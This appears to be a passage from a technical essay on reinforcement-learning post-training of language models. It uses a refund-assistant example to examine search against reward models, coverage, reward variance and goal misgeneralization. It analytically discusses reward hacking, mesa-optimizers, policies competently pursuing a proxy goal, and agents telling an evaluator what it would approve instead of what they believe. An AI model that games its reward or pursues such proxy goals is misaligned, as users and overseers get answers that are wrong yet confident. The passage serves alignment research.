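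Marino and colleagues estimated the gap on simulated robots by using gradient ascent to improve the network's action distribution in 100 random states. The gaps were small compared with the objective and hardly affected how well the robots performed when tested. The estimates relied on learned value functions, which may be biased, and on states from the environments where the robots had trained. The result is good evidence that amortization works on the training distribution, but it does not show how large the gap gets when conditions change.

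### One outdated entry

Suppose a customer asks a question to which the manual's answer is outdated. Before reinforcement learning, the policy gives the true answer 10% of the time and the manual's answer 90% of the time. The reward model scores the true answer 1 and the manual's answer 0, and $\beta$ is 0.2.

The optimum multiplies the true answer's probability by $e^{1/0.2} = e^5 \approx 148$ and leaves the other answer's probability unchanged. The weights are then $0.1 \times 148 = 14.8$ and $0.9$, so after rescaling the true answer has a probability of 94%.

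Best-of-16 samples 16 replies from the starting policy and returns the one the reward model scores highest. It fails only if all 16 are wrong, so it gives the true answer with probability $1 - 0.9^{16}$, or 81%. It would need 28 samples to pass the optimum's 94%.

The trained policy's accuracy on this question can't be calculated in the same way, because it depends on which assistant training produced. An assistant that says what is true could answer correctly almost every time and beat best-of-16. The manual-following assistant might give the true answer 1% of the time. In that case the amortization gap on this prompt would be about 0.56, on a scale where a true answer is worth 1, although it could be zero on the training prompts.

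Adding search to the manual-following assistant has limited benefit, because search can choose only among the candidate replies and training has made the right one rarer. When the true answer makes up only 1% of the policy's replies, best-of-16 finds it 15% of the time, compared with 81% when the candidates come from the starting policy.

### Where search calls the reward model

Best-of-n is the simplest explicit search. The system draws $n$ complete replies from a policy, scores each once with the reward model, and returns the highest-scoring reply, without changing any weights. Lambert notes that "Pro" tiers of chat products, which spend extra computation on each answer, often use related techniques.

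Reward-guided decoding scores a reply while it is being written. The policy proposes several continuations, such as five possible next sentences, and a scoring model rates each one. The system keeps the best continuation and repeats this until the reply is complete. A version called beam search keeps several partial replies at once. If it keeps four, tries four continuations of each and takes ten steps to finish, it calls the scoring model 160 times for one reply.

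Tree search can also go back to a branch it had neglected. The best-known kind, Monte Carlo tree search, repeats four steps:

1. Starting from the prompt, the system walks down the tree of partial replies it has built so far. At each fork it favours branches with high average scores, with a bonus for branches it has rarely tried.
2. At the end of the path, the policy proposes new continuations, which become new branches.
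3. The system scores a new branch. It calls the reward model here, either on the partial reply or after the policy has quickly written the rest.
4. The score goes into the running average of every branch on the path.

After a fixed number of rounds, the system follows the branch it visited most often. Superhuman Go programs rely on this kind of search, but *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) observes that a single pass through a trained network is enough for some simpler tasks.

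Guided decoding and tree search often need a score for an unfinished reply, which an ordinary reward model does not provide. Developers therefore train a process reward model, which scores individual steps, or a value function, which predicts how the finished reply will score. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) surveys many such systems, including one that scores parts of a function call during beam search and others that score agents' intermediate actions.

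These partial scores can bring the original problem back. Suppose the shop trains a value function on the same questions as the assistant. Replies that open with "According to the manual" always scored 1 in training, so the value function may rate that opening highly even when the manual's entry is outdated. Guided decoding would then discard the branch that cites the notice before the accurate reward model scored any complete reply. Best-of-n avoids this because it scores only complete replies.

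### How search uses the reward model's judgment, and its errors

Razin and colleagues proved that a reward model that is perfectly accurate on a prompt is always optimal for best-of-n on that prompt, whatever the policy and whatever $n$. Such a model ranks the $n$ candidates in the same order as the true reward does, so the reply it ranks first is the best of them. They also showed that this guarantee doesn't extend to training, where a less accurate reward model can do better.

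The theorem applies equally to situations that nobody foresaw. On an outdated entry, explicit search returns a true answer as long as one is among its candidates and the reward model scores it highest. Search therefore applies the reward model's scoring directly to new situations, whereas a trained policy generalizes from the behavior it learned in training.

Search also finds whatever errors the reward model has. Suppose one reply in a thousand from the starting policy is a strange false answer that a flawed reward model scores 2. True answers still make up 10% of the replies, and the reward model is right about everything else. The chance of returning the true answer is then as follows:

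| Replies sampled | With the accurate reward model | With the flawed reward model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 16 | 81% | 80% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 94% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 37% |
| 8,192 | almost 100% | 0.03% |

A flaw that hardly matters with 16 samples ruins the system with 8,192, because the search is now nearly certain to come across it.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved a general version of this pattern. They compare best-of-n with some good policy $\pi_g$ and, once $n$ is large enough, bound its shortfall in true reward, up to a constant factor, by

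$$R_{\max}\,\frac{C \log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)}{n} \;+\; \sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon, \qquad C = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_g}\!\left[\frac{\pi_g(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, and $\varepsilon^2$ is the reward model's average squared error on replies from the starting policy. The coverage $C$ is large when the starting policy rarely produces the replies that the good policy often produces. For a policy that always gives the true answer about the outdated entry, $C$ is 10. The first term shrinks with more samples because they are more likely to include a good candidate. The second term grows because more samples also include rarer replies on which the reward model may be badly wrong.

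Huang and colleagues' experiments show both effects. With Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, and 8,192 candidate replies for each school mathematics problem, the weakest of four reward models lowered accuracy by 5.6% compared with taking a single reply, while the largest raised it by 13.1%. They also propose a more cautious search that limits how much it favours replies the starting policy rarely writes. This search left accuracy roughly unchanged with the weakest reward model and raised it by 12.4% with the largest.

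Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, dispute how much this counts against best-of-n. They measure success by win rate, which is how often the chosen reply has a higher true reward than an ordinary reply from the starting policy, with ties counting half. By that standard, best-of-n with a well-chosen $n$ is optimal under mild conditions. They agree that best-of-n still exploits the reward model's errors when $n$ is large, and offer a variant that provably avoids this.

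Choosing $n$ well is hard because the top score among the candidates can only stay level or rise as one adds more, even when true quality starts to fall. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) illustrates this with three language models on 1,319 mathematics problems, where one cannot identify the best number of samples from the reward model's scores.

Both theoretical analyses treat one prompt at a time and measure the reward model's error on replies to that prompt, so their guarantees hold in a new situation only if the reward model is accurate there. The argument about accurate reward models assumes that it is, but in a real system it may not be. A reward model is itself a trained network, and outdated entries may be as new to it as they are to the policy. It could have learned "matches the manual" as its own proxy for truth, in which case best-of-n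 would reliably select the manual's answer.

### Comparisons of search with training

The quality of a real reward model seems to affect best-of-n results more directly than it affects a trained policy. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 replies on tasks such as mathematics, coding and factual questions. The reward models' scores on their benchmark had a correlation of 0.87 with the results. They then trained policies by PPO with 17 reward models. Among those that shared the policy's base model and training prompts, reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies.

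These results fit the idea that training adds steps between a reward model's scores and the system's behaviour, but they do not show that any policy learned a different goal.

Whether training or search gets better results depends strongly on the task. *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* (2025), which studies programs that draw pictures, compared an early training checkpoint with later ones, using each checkpoint's best result from many attempts. The later checkpoints stayed ahead, though their lead shrank as the number of attempts grew. By extrapolating the curves, the paper estimated that the early checkpoint would need between one million and 100 million samples to catch up. For mathematics, it cites an earlier estimate of 100 to 1,000 samples. The extrapolation goes far beyond what the team could run, but it suggests that training can make a model commonly produce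 replies that search would almost never find.

In one image-generation experiment, however, the advantage of training over best-of-$n$ shrank or reversed when $n$ was large. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) reports that Wang and Ying compared trained versions of an image model with best-of-$n$ from the untrained version, on prompts held out from training. The paper warns that best-of-$n$ can overfit to the model that picks the winner, so a different model served as judge and the winning images were checked by hand.

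These held-out prompts resemble the training prompts, so the comparisons concern quality and compute under familiar conditions. The refund case concerns whether the two methods behave differently when the situation changes in a way that training never penalized.

### Search inside a trained policy

A trained policy could itself contain a search. The formula for amortized optimization doesn't restrict how $f_\theta$ computes a reply from a prompt, and for some problems, searching may be the best way to produce good answers.

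In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term mesa-optimizer for a trained network that is itself an optimizer. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented explicitly inside the system. A mesa-optimizer's internal objective is its mesa-objective. A network that has learned thousands of good responses may behave as if it were pursuing a goal, but it is not a mesa-optimizer if it produces those responses without comparing options.

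In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner and colleagues studied the network inside the chess program Leela Chess Zero. The full program combines this network with a tree search. The network learns partly by predicting which moves the search will favour, so it is an amortized version of the search. The researchers tested the network with the tree search turned off. On a set of difficult puzzles, a simple probe of the network's internal activity could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. Altering the activity tied to that future move also disrupted the network's choice of its current move.

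This is good evidence of looking ahead, but following one promising line of play falls short of comparing many lines by an explicit objective. The Sokoban agent that Bush and colleagues studied comes closer to the definition because its planning resembled a search. However, they decoded the agent's plans, and identifying a mesa-objective would require finding a separate representation of what makes one plan better than another.

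A trained policy that searches internally ranks its options by whatever criterion the network learned, rather than by the reward model itself. The refund assistant might consider several answers before replying and rank them by how well they agree with the manual. In training, this would lead it to the same answers that the reward model favors. When a manual entry is outdated, the assistant would reject the true answer, and a more thorough search would make it do so more consistently.

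The objection therefore shows that it is too simple to treat trained policies as collections of fixed responses, but it does not refute the second premise. Planning may also change how a policy fails, because a policy that plans can keep competently pursuing the wrong outcome in situations where one with fixed responses would just act incompetently.

### Designs between the two ends

Many systems combine learning with search, so it is more useful to describe how often, and on what, a system uses the reward model than to classify it as one or the other. Go programs use trained networks to suggest moves and evaluate positions, and focus their search on the most promising ones. Similarly, *AIRL-S* (2025) trains a language model policy and a step-by-step reward model together, then uses the reward model to guide best-of-n, beam search or tree search when the policy answers. The pair did 11% better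 than the original language model guided by a reward model from another source.

Reasoning models, which write a long train of thought before they answer, can propose an answer, find a fault in it and try another. This is a kind of search carried out in text, but the same trained network usually does both the proposing and the checking. A refund assistant could reason for a page about the manual and the notices and still choose the manual out of learned habit. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that search against a separate reward model is slower and uses more compute than such self-correction, but is more flexible and performs better.

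Outside tools can move a reasoning model closer to explicit search. The second premise does not hold for a coding agent while it can run the same tests that graded it in training, but it holds again when the agent gets a task without tests.

Developers can also turn the results of search into training data. In rejection sampling, they generate several replies to each prompt, keep those that the reward model scores highest, and train the policy to produce them. After each round, the policy can directly produce the kind of reply that previously took many samples to find. The refund shop could use this method to teach its assistant about outdated manual entries, provided that some of the prompts involve those entries. If every prompt comes from the period when the manual was correct, the highest-scoring replies agree with the manual, and the new training data fit both refund goals as well as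 the old data did.

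## What a reward model cannot teach because the policy never tries it

The argument's third premise is that the reward model scores only the replies the policy generates. Because training relies on on-policy sampling, this limit matters more when the policy rarely generates the replies it needs to learn.

### Rare replies

If the policy writes a particular reply with probability $p$, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ samples is $1-(1-p)^n$. Suppose developers draw 4,000 samples for one prompt. A reply with a probability of 0.001 will appear about four times. A reply with a probability of one in a million has a 0.4% chance of appearing, and would need about 700,000 samples for an even chance. The reward model might rank this reply above everything the policy did write, but that would make no difference to training unless the reply was sampled.

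Training changes the probabilities of unsampled replies too. Making one true answer more likely also raises the probability of similar wordings, because they depend on many of the same weights. When training makes a false answer less likely, the probability it loses goes to other replies. But these changes are side effects of the scores that other replies received, so the lost probability may go to a different false answer.

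GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common algorithm for training reasoning models, samples a group of replies to each prompt and converts each reward $r_i$ into an advantage:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r + \epsilon}.$$

Here $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If every reply in the group fails, every advantage is zero and the prompt adds nothing to the reward-driven part of the update, as *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out. Suppose the refund assistant gives the true answer to some question 1% of the time. With groups of 16, 85% of the groups contain no true answer. In those groups, the reward model correctly scores all 16 replies zero, but the scores have no effect.

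### Accurate rankings with little to learn from

Training can also be slow when an accurate reward model barely separates the replies that do appear. Razin and colleagues measure this separation by the reward variance:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big)^2\Big].$$

The right-hand side is half the average squared gap between the scores of two independently sampled replies. Unlike accuracy, it depends on the size of the gaps and on how often the policy produces each reply.

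Suppose a customer asks about a rule that a notice has changed. The policy has three possible replies, and two reward models score them as follows:

| Reply | Probability under the policy | True reward | Accurate reward model | Less accurate reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the new rule | 0.01% | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Refers the customer to the shop | 50% | 0.5 | 0.02 | 1 |
| Quotes the old rule | 49.99% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

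The accurate reward model ranks all three pairs correctly. Its reward variance is only 0.0002, because it gives nearly equal scores to the two replies that the policy writes. Rescaling the scores to a standard range would not raise the variance, since they already run from 0 to 1. The other reward model ranks one of the three pairs wrong, but its variance is 0.25, the highest possible on that range.

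On average, the first update under the less accurate reward model pushes the policy about 50 times as hard towards referring the customer. The policy soon stops quoting the old rule, and its true reward rises from 0.25 to about 0.5. The same improvement takes much longer under the accurate reward model. But the less accurate one would never raise the policy's true reward past 0.5, because it ranks a referral above the right answer.

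Razin and colleagues proved a general lower bound on training time. Let $V$ be the starting policy's reward variance, averaged over the training prompts. The time needed to raise the average reward on a prompt by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as $V^{-1/3}$ as $V$ shrinks, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes the lower bound ten times as long. Earlier work had shown that the gradient is small when the variance is small. Razin and colleagues showed that the higher derivatives are small too, so the gradient can't grow quickly once training starts. The theorem assumes exact gradients and very small steps.

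They also proved that the best reward model depends on the policy, at least for a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every reply. A reward model may give clearly different scores to the replies one policy usually produces, but nearly equal scores to the usual replies of another.

Their main experiment trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model. A high-quality reward model called ArmoRM stood in for human preferences and supplied the true reward. Five other reward models learned from its labels, using different shares of replies written by the policy. The researchers made a sixth by squeezing the true reward's scores together without changing their order, and they put all the reward models on the same scale before training. Four of the scoring functions they compared were these:

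| Source of the scores | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own replies |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained only on the policy's replies | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Reward model trained only on other replies | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| True reward with squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% |

The squeezed version raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, one learned reward model worked better than the true reward. With longer training, the policies trained on learned reward models levelled off sooner, and their true reward could fall because of reward hacking.

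After one pass, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's replies. An average of variance and accuracy correlated most strongly, at 0.94. These correlations come from only a few scoring functions, one of which the team built to combine perfect accuracy with low variance, so the negative correlation is not evidence that accuracy does harm.

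### Coverage

In the three-reply example, the accurate reward model strongly favours the new rule, but the policy almost never states it. This is poor coverage, which also limits best-of-$n$. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, measure coverage by the largest factor by which the best policy raises the probability of any reply:

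$$C_{\mathrm{cov}} = \sup_{x,y}\; \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

As before, $\pi^*$ is the best policy under the penalty for drifting. A high value means poor coverage. Informally, it is the number of replies one has to draw from the starting policy before a high reward turns up by chance. Foster and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, any algorithm that works by sampling from the model needs a number of samples on the order of

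$$\min\Big\{C_{\mathrm{cov}},\; e^{R_{\max}/\beta}\Big\},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. The exponential appears because the penalty stops the best policy from raising any reply's probability by more than that factor. With rewards from 0 to 1 and $\beta = 0.2$, the factor is 148. A true answer that starts at one in a million, with every other reply scoring 0, would therefore reach only 0.015% even if training worked perfectly. With $\beta = 0.05$ the best policy would give the answer 99.8% of the time, but finding that policy could take about a million samples.

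In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) measure the share of a good source's replies that the model is at least $N$ times less likely to write than the source is, where $N$ is the sampling budget. They prove that keeping this share low is necessary and sufficient for best-of-$N$ to succeed. For reinforcement learning, they describe the need for coverage as widely believed but less well understood.

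*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) analyses reinforcement learning for a simplified language model with one right answer per prompt. If the model starts with probability $\alpha$ of giving that answer, the number of rewards it needs grows roughly in proportion to $1/\alpha$. If it starts no better than random guessing, that number can grow exponentially with the length of the answer. Rewarding each correct step avoids this exponential growth. For example, someone guessing a 20-digit code has one chance in $10^{20}$ of getting it right, but if they learn after each digit whether it is correct, they need at most 200 guesses.

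### Behaviours that start near zero

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested the role of coverage by changing it directly. They rewarded models only for including the whole of a particular film quotation. Reinforcement learning raised the rate at which Qwen2-7B did this from 3.5% to 99.9%, and raised Qwen3-1.7B's rate from 0.5% to 10%. The larger Qwen3-8B never produced the quotation at the start and never learned to. Once training on examples had raised its starting rate to 43%, reinforcement learning took it to 100%.

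When the reward gave partial credit for how close the text came to the quotation, Qwen3-1.7B reached nearly 50%. On one competition mathematics problem, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 3.9% to 10% with a reward for the right answer alone, and to 92% when a judge also gave credit for five intermediate results.

Clay and colleagues conclude that a detailed, accurate reward can teach behaviours that have almost no probability at the start, but their evidence for the most extreme cases is weaker than this suggests. A starting rate of 3.9% is low but far from zero. When they first trained the model to avoid the right answer, its rate started at 0% and stayed there even with partial credit for intermediate results, though the model did begin to earn that credit.

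Reinforcement learning may need only very few successes to work. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) taught three small language models two operations on strings of digits, then used reinforcement learning to train them to chain the operations together. Beforehand, all three performed each operation almost perfectly, but none solved a single held-out chain in 64 attempts. Two learned nothing from reinforcement learning, while the third, Gemma-3-1B, rose from 0% to 48%. According to the training logs, Gemma could solve 6 of the 2,000 training prompts at least once in 64 attempts before reinforcement learning began.

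### Does the starting model set a limit?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) make the best-known case for a limit in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. In mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their starting models on a single attempt, but the starting models overtook them when given enough attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a starting model with 32 billion parameters led by about 9% at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that current training makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already reach, and that its reasoning abilities are "bounded by the base model".

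One reply is that a model given many attempts can guess the right answer. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted a correct answer as a success only if a language model acting as judge also found the reasoning sound. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead of its starting model at every number of attempts $k$ up to 1,024.

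Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and read some of the reasoning themselves. The starting model had correctly answered 25 of the hardest school mathematics questions, and for 24 of them at least one of its solutions was sound. They checked few problems, and Wen and colleagues' judge may make mistakes, so the disagreement remains open.

Averages can also hide gains and losses on individual questions. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, compared models question by question, allowing up to thousands of attempts. After unusually long reinforcement learning, one model solved 48 questions that its starting model had not, but no longer solved 175 that its starting model had. Both solved another 2,388. Training mostly improved reliability. On a hard graph-colouring task, an earlier version of the trained model was right on 96% of single attempts, compared with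 12% for the starting model, and both solved every question within 2,048 attempts.

The network may still be able to produce the lost solutions. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) reports that training mainly lowers the probability of the first step into an alternative solution. When the researchers inserted such a step into the model's failed attempts, the model completed 17.6% of them correctly.

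In other experiments, models learned new combinations of skills. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, the model handled larger puzzles and solutions with structures it had not seen in training. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) cites two further studies as evidence that long training or carefully built tasks can produce behaviours that do not appear even in extensive sampling from the starting model. In one, Yuan and colleagues taught models separate functions, then used reinforcement learning to teach them to combine these. *Select and Improve* (2026) found no such improvement unless the model had first seen some examples of combined problems.

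Qu offers a plausible way to reconcile these results. Reinforcement learning can build new combinations if the policy occasionally samples a successful one during training, and it stalls if the policy never does. A permanent ceiling is also doubtful, because each round of training changes what the policy samples in the next. After a thousand updates, a reply that the policy never samples now may be a small variation on one it gives often. There is strong evidence, though, that learning depends on sampling successes, or at least partial successes that earn some reward.

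### Exploration bonuses and replies from elsewhere

An exploration bonus is extra reward for replies unlike those the policy has already tried. Developers train on $r(x,y) + b(x,y)$, where the bonus $b$ shrinks as such replies become familiar. Foster and colleagues describe a method, XPO, that builds a bonus into the training objective. In their simplified setting, the number of scores XPO needs does not depend on coverage.

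Nobody knows whether developers can optimize XPO's objective efficiently, and the lower bound on sampling still applies to any algorithm of this kind. Foster and colleagues' SpannerSampling needs few scores, but its running time still grows when coverage is poor. Exploration of this kind therefore reduces the number of scores needed more reliably than it reduces computation. Needing fewer scores is most useful when people have to supply them, and less so when a reward model can produce them easily.

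Developers can also use off-policy data, meaning replies that the current policy did not write. Cai and colleagues looked for mathematics problems that a model could barely solve or could not solve in 256 attempts. In each of three rounds, a stronger model wrote solutions to 20 such problems, and the weaker model learned to imitate them before undergoing ordinary reinforcement learning. Across five starting models, the share of test problems solved within 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points. Reinforcement learning without the examples lowered it by 0.5 points.

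This method needs a source of good replies, such as the refund shop's staff. An accurate reward model can then pick out the best ones, whoever wrote them. As with rejection sampling, the method helps only with questions that somebody thought to include.

### Undiscovered solutions and uncorrected dispositions

A policy may fail to discover a good behaviour even when training includes the situations that call for it. It keeps giving bad replies, and the reward model keeps scoring them low. Developers can see these low scores and respond with more samples, partial credit, a bonus or demonstrations.

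A bad disposition can also survive because the situation that would trigger it never comes up in training. The refund assistant that follows the manual gets no low score that would alert its developers to the problem. Sampling more replies to the same questions would not expose it. An exploration bonus would not expose it either, because an unusual answer to a question the manual answers correctly is usually false, and an accurate reward model would score it 0.

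Rare situations combine the two difficulties. Suppose one training question in 1,000 concerns an outdated entry, and the assistant gives the true answer to such questions 1% of the time. Such an answer then appears on average once in 100,000 samples, so a run of 4,000 samples has a 4% chance of containing one.

An agent that acts over many steps can also discover new situations by trying new actions. If the refund assistant has to open the notices itself, and earns full reward without doing so, it may rarely open them. It would then miss any training case in which a notice mattered. A bonus for opening unfamiliar documents could help.

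An experiment by Clay and colleagues suggests that training can mostly affect situations similar to those it covers. They trained a version of OLMo 3, an open language model, with random rewards on 100 mathematics prompts. Its score on school mathematics problems fell from 86% to about 32%, but its scores on general knowledge and instruction-following tests fell by only two or three points. With 10,000 varied prompts, all three scores collapsed. Random rewards are an unusual kind of training, and corrections from an accurate reward model may spread further than this damage did.

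### Would unlimited training data solve the problem?

In principle, unlimited training data would remove this problem, because the policy would meet every situation and try every reply, so the reward model's whole judgment would eventually shape its behaviour. This holds only if the policy can represent the best behaviour, training actually reaches it, and the data include every situation that matters.

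A network that is too small cannot store the right response to everything. Training then favours the common cases, because getting a rare exception wrong lowers average reward only slightly.

Even a large enough network may not reach the best policy, because gradient steps can settle on a worse one. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) proves this for a simplified model that reasons in steps. If the starting model chooses the right step too rarely, training can strengthen a faulty line of reasoning that sometimes reaches the correct answer. Training also needs sampling to keep producing alternatives. A language model normally gives every possible reply some positive probability, but as Wu and colleagues note, many correct replies are too unlikely to appear in any realistic number of samples.

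A policy can come close to the best average reward and still fail badly in a rare situation. If the situation makes up a fraction $p$ of training and the policy's reward there is $g$ below the best possible, this adds only $pg$ to its average shortfall. A policy with an average shortfall of $\varepsilon$ may therefore fall short by as much as $\varepsilon/p$ in that situation. For example, an assistant with an average reward of 0.999 could be wrong about every outdated entry if such entries made up one question in 1,000.

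The hardest condition to meet is that training includes every situation that matters. The two refund goals would earn exactly the same reward even on a billion refund questions from before the manual went out of date.

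## Different goals that earn the same reward in training

The fourth premise is that several goals can earn the same reward in training. A short calculation for the refund shop shows how closely their rewards can match.

### Two reward models and one trained network

For a question $x$, let $t(x)$ be the true answer and $m(x)$ the manual's answer. The shop's reward model checks for the truth. Imagine a second reward model that checks only for agreement with the manual:

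$$r_{\text{true}}(x,y) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } y = t(x)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad\quad r_{\text{manual}}(x,y) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } y = m(x)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

During training every entry in the manual is correct, so $t(x) = m(x)$ for every question. The two reward models therefore give the same score to every possible answer, including answers the policy never writes. A policy gradient update uses only the reward model's score. If the developers trained the assistant once with each reward model, using the same starting weights and random numbers, they would get identical weights.

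The finished assistant would then be the same whether or not the shop had used the accurate reward model, no matter how large the network was or how long it was trained.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) defines this situation for levels of a game. A level is "proxy non-distinguishing" if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. For example, in a maze with the cheese in the corner, an agent that heads for the corner always gets the cheese. Training on such levels gives no signal against the proxy. On a distinguishing level, some policies that pursue the proxy fall short of the true goal, and training there discourages them. For the refund assistant, a question about an outdated entry would serve as a distinguishing level.

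Exact ties in reward are probably rare outside invented examples, but the argument does not depend on them. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) require only that the proxy correlate with the intended goal in training and diverge from it later. They consider this a weak condition because complex environments contain many proxies. They also require training to be varied enough to teach robust skills, because an agent that has only memorized a sequence of moves will fail in new situations without pursuing any goal.

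### Three definitions of goal misgeneralization

So far, goal misgeneralization has meant that a policy stays competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. A precise definition also needs a definition of competence and a way to recognise a goal from behaviour.

Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a trajectory $\tau$, the record of what a policy did and what happened. On one explanation the policy is an agent pursuing some reward function $R$. On the other it is a "device" $d$, a fixed routine with no goal. Each explanation gets a probability by averaging over its possible versions:

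$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d).$$

The weights $\eta$ represent how plausible each reward function or routine was beforehand. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if, in the new environment, it earns low reward and $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ on average.

Langosco and colleagues checked the definition on a small grid where the possible goals were the squares an agent could reach. One policy kept walking to the place where the goal had been in training. The agent explanation made its path about eight million times as probable as the device explanation did. Another policy had memorized one route and moved at random when it started elsewhere, and the calculation gave it only a 7% probability of being an agent. They acknowledge that the sums quickly become intractable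 in larger environments and that a sensible prior over goals is hard to choose.

The definition also leaves open how low "low reward" is. The manual-following assistant earns 0.95 on average after launch but 0 on questions about outdated entries. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) suggest calling an agent's performance detrimental only if it is worse than what would happen if nobody deployed the agent. By this standard, an assistant with the wrong goal could still be worth deploying.

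*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives a definition that doesn't use probabilities and applies to any learning system. A model is capable of a task in some setting if developers could tune it to do the task well there faster than they could teach it from scratch. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it already does the corresponding task well without tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in a new setting, the model is capable of the intended task but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one. The definition does not require the network to represent a goal internally.

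If an assistant quotes old rules because it cannot read the notices, the capability condition excludes it. Langosco and colleagues' definition might include it, since "follow the manual" would still explain its behaviour well.

The most formal version comes from Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They represent the environment as a causal diagram and a change of circumstances as an intervention $\sigma$ on it. Let $\mathcal{S}$ be the set of circumstances available for training. The training environment is ambiguous between the training objective $U$ and another objective $\tilde U$ if both have the same optimal policies throughout $\mathcal{S}$:

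$$\arg\max_\pi\, \mathbb{E}^\pi_\sigma[U] = \arg\max_\pi\, \mathbb{E}^\pi_\sigma[\tilde U] \quad \text{for every } \sigma \in \mathcal{S}.$$

They call this goal-environment ambiguity. The two objectives diverge substantially if, in some other circumstances, every policy that is optimal for $\tilde U$ is very bad for $U$. In the refund shop, $U$ rewards truth and $\tilde U$ rewards agreement with the manual, so they diverge on a day when customers ask only about outdated entries. An agent goal-misgeneralizes if it is optimal for $U$ throughout training but, in new circumstances, is optimal for $\tilde U$ and very bad for $U$.

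| Definition | Sign of competence in the new situation | Sign of the wrong goal |
|---|---|---|
| Langosco and colleagues | Some goal explains the behaviour better than a fixed routine does | Low reward |
| Shah and colleagues | Quick tuning would be enough for the intended task | Behaviour fits another goal and not the intended one |
| Friedl and colleagues | Behaviour is optimal for another objective | Behaviour is far from optimal for the training objective |

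Friedl and colleagues then prove a general consequence of the fourth premise. If a training method might produce any agent that is optimal in the training circumstances, and the environment is ambiguous between $U$ and a substantially divergent $\tilde U$, then the method may produce an agent that pursues $\tilde U$ in new circumstances.

The result assumes that the training method doesn't favour any agent over others that do equally well in training. Real training methods do favour some of these agents, because of the network's design, its starting weights and the update rule. The proof therefore shows that training could produce an agent with an unintended goal, but not how likely this is. A developer who wants to rule it out has to find something other than the training scores that favours the intended goal.

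Their main theorem, about getting AI systems to report honestly what they believe, is narrower. According to the theorem, if an evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may produce an agent that gives the answers the evaluator would approve. The theorem doesn't cover a reward model that is right everywhere, but the general result still does, because it assumes nothing about the evaluator's accuracy outside training.

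### Loss of competence and wrong rewards

The earlier example of a sloppy reward model showed that a wrong goal is different from a wrong reward. It is also different from a loss of competence. When a manual and a notice disagree, an assistant that has never dealt with such a conflict might give an answer that mixes the two, whereas the assistant with the manual goal fluently quotes the old rule.

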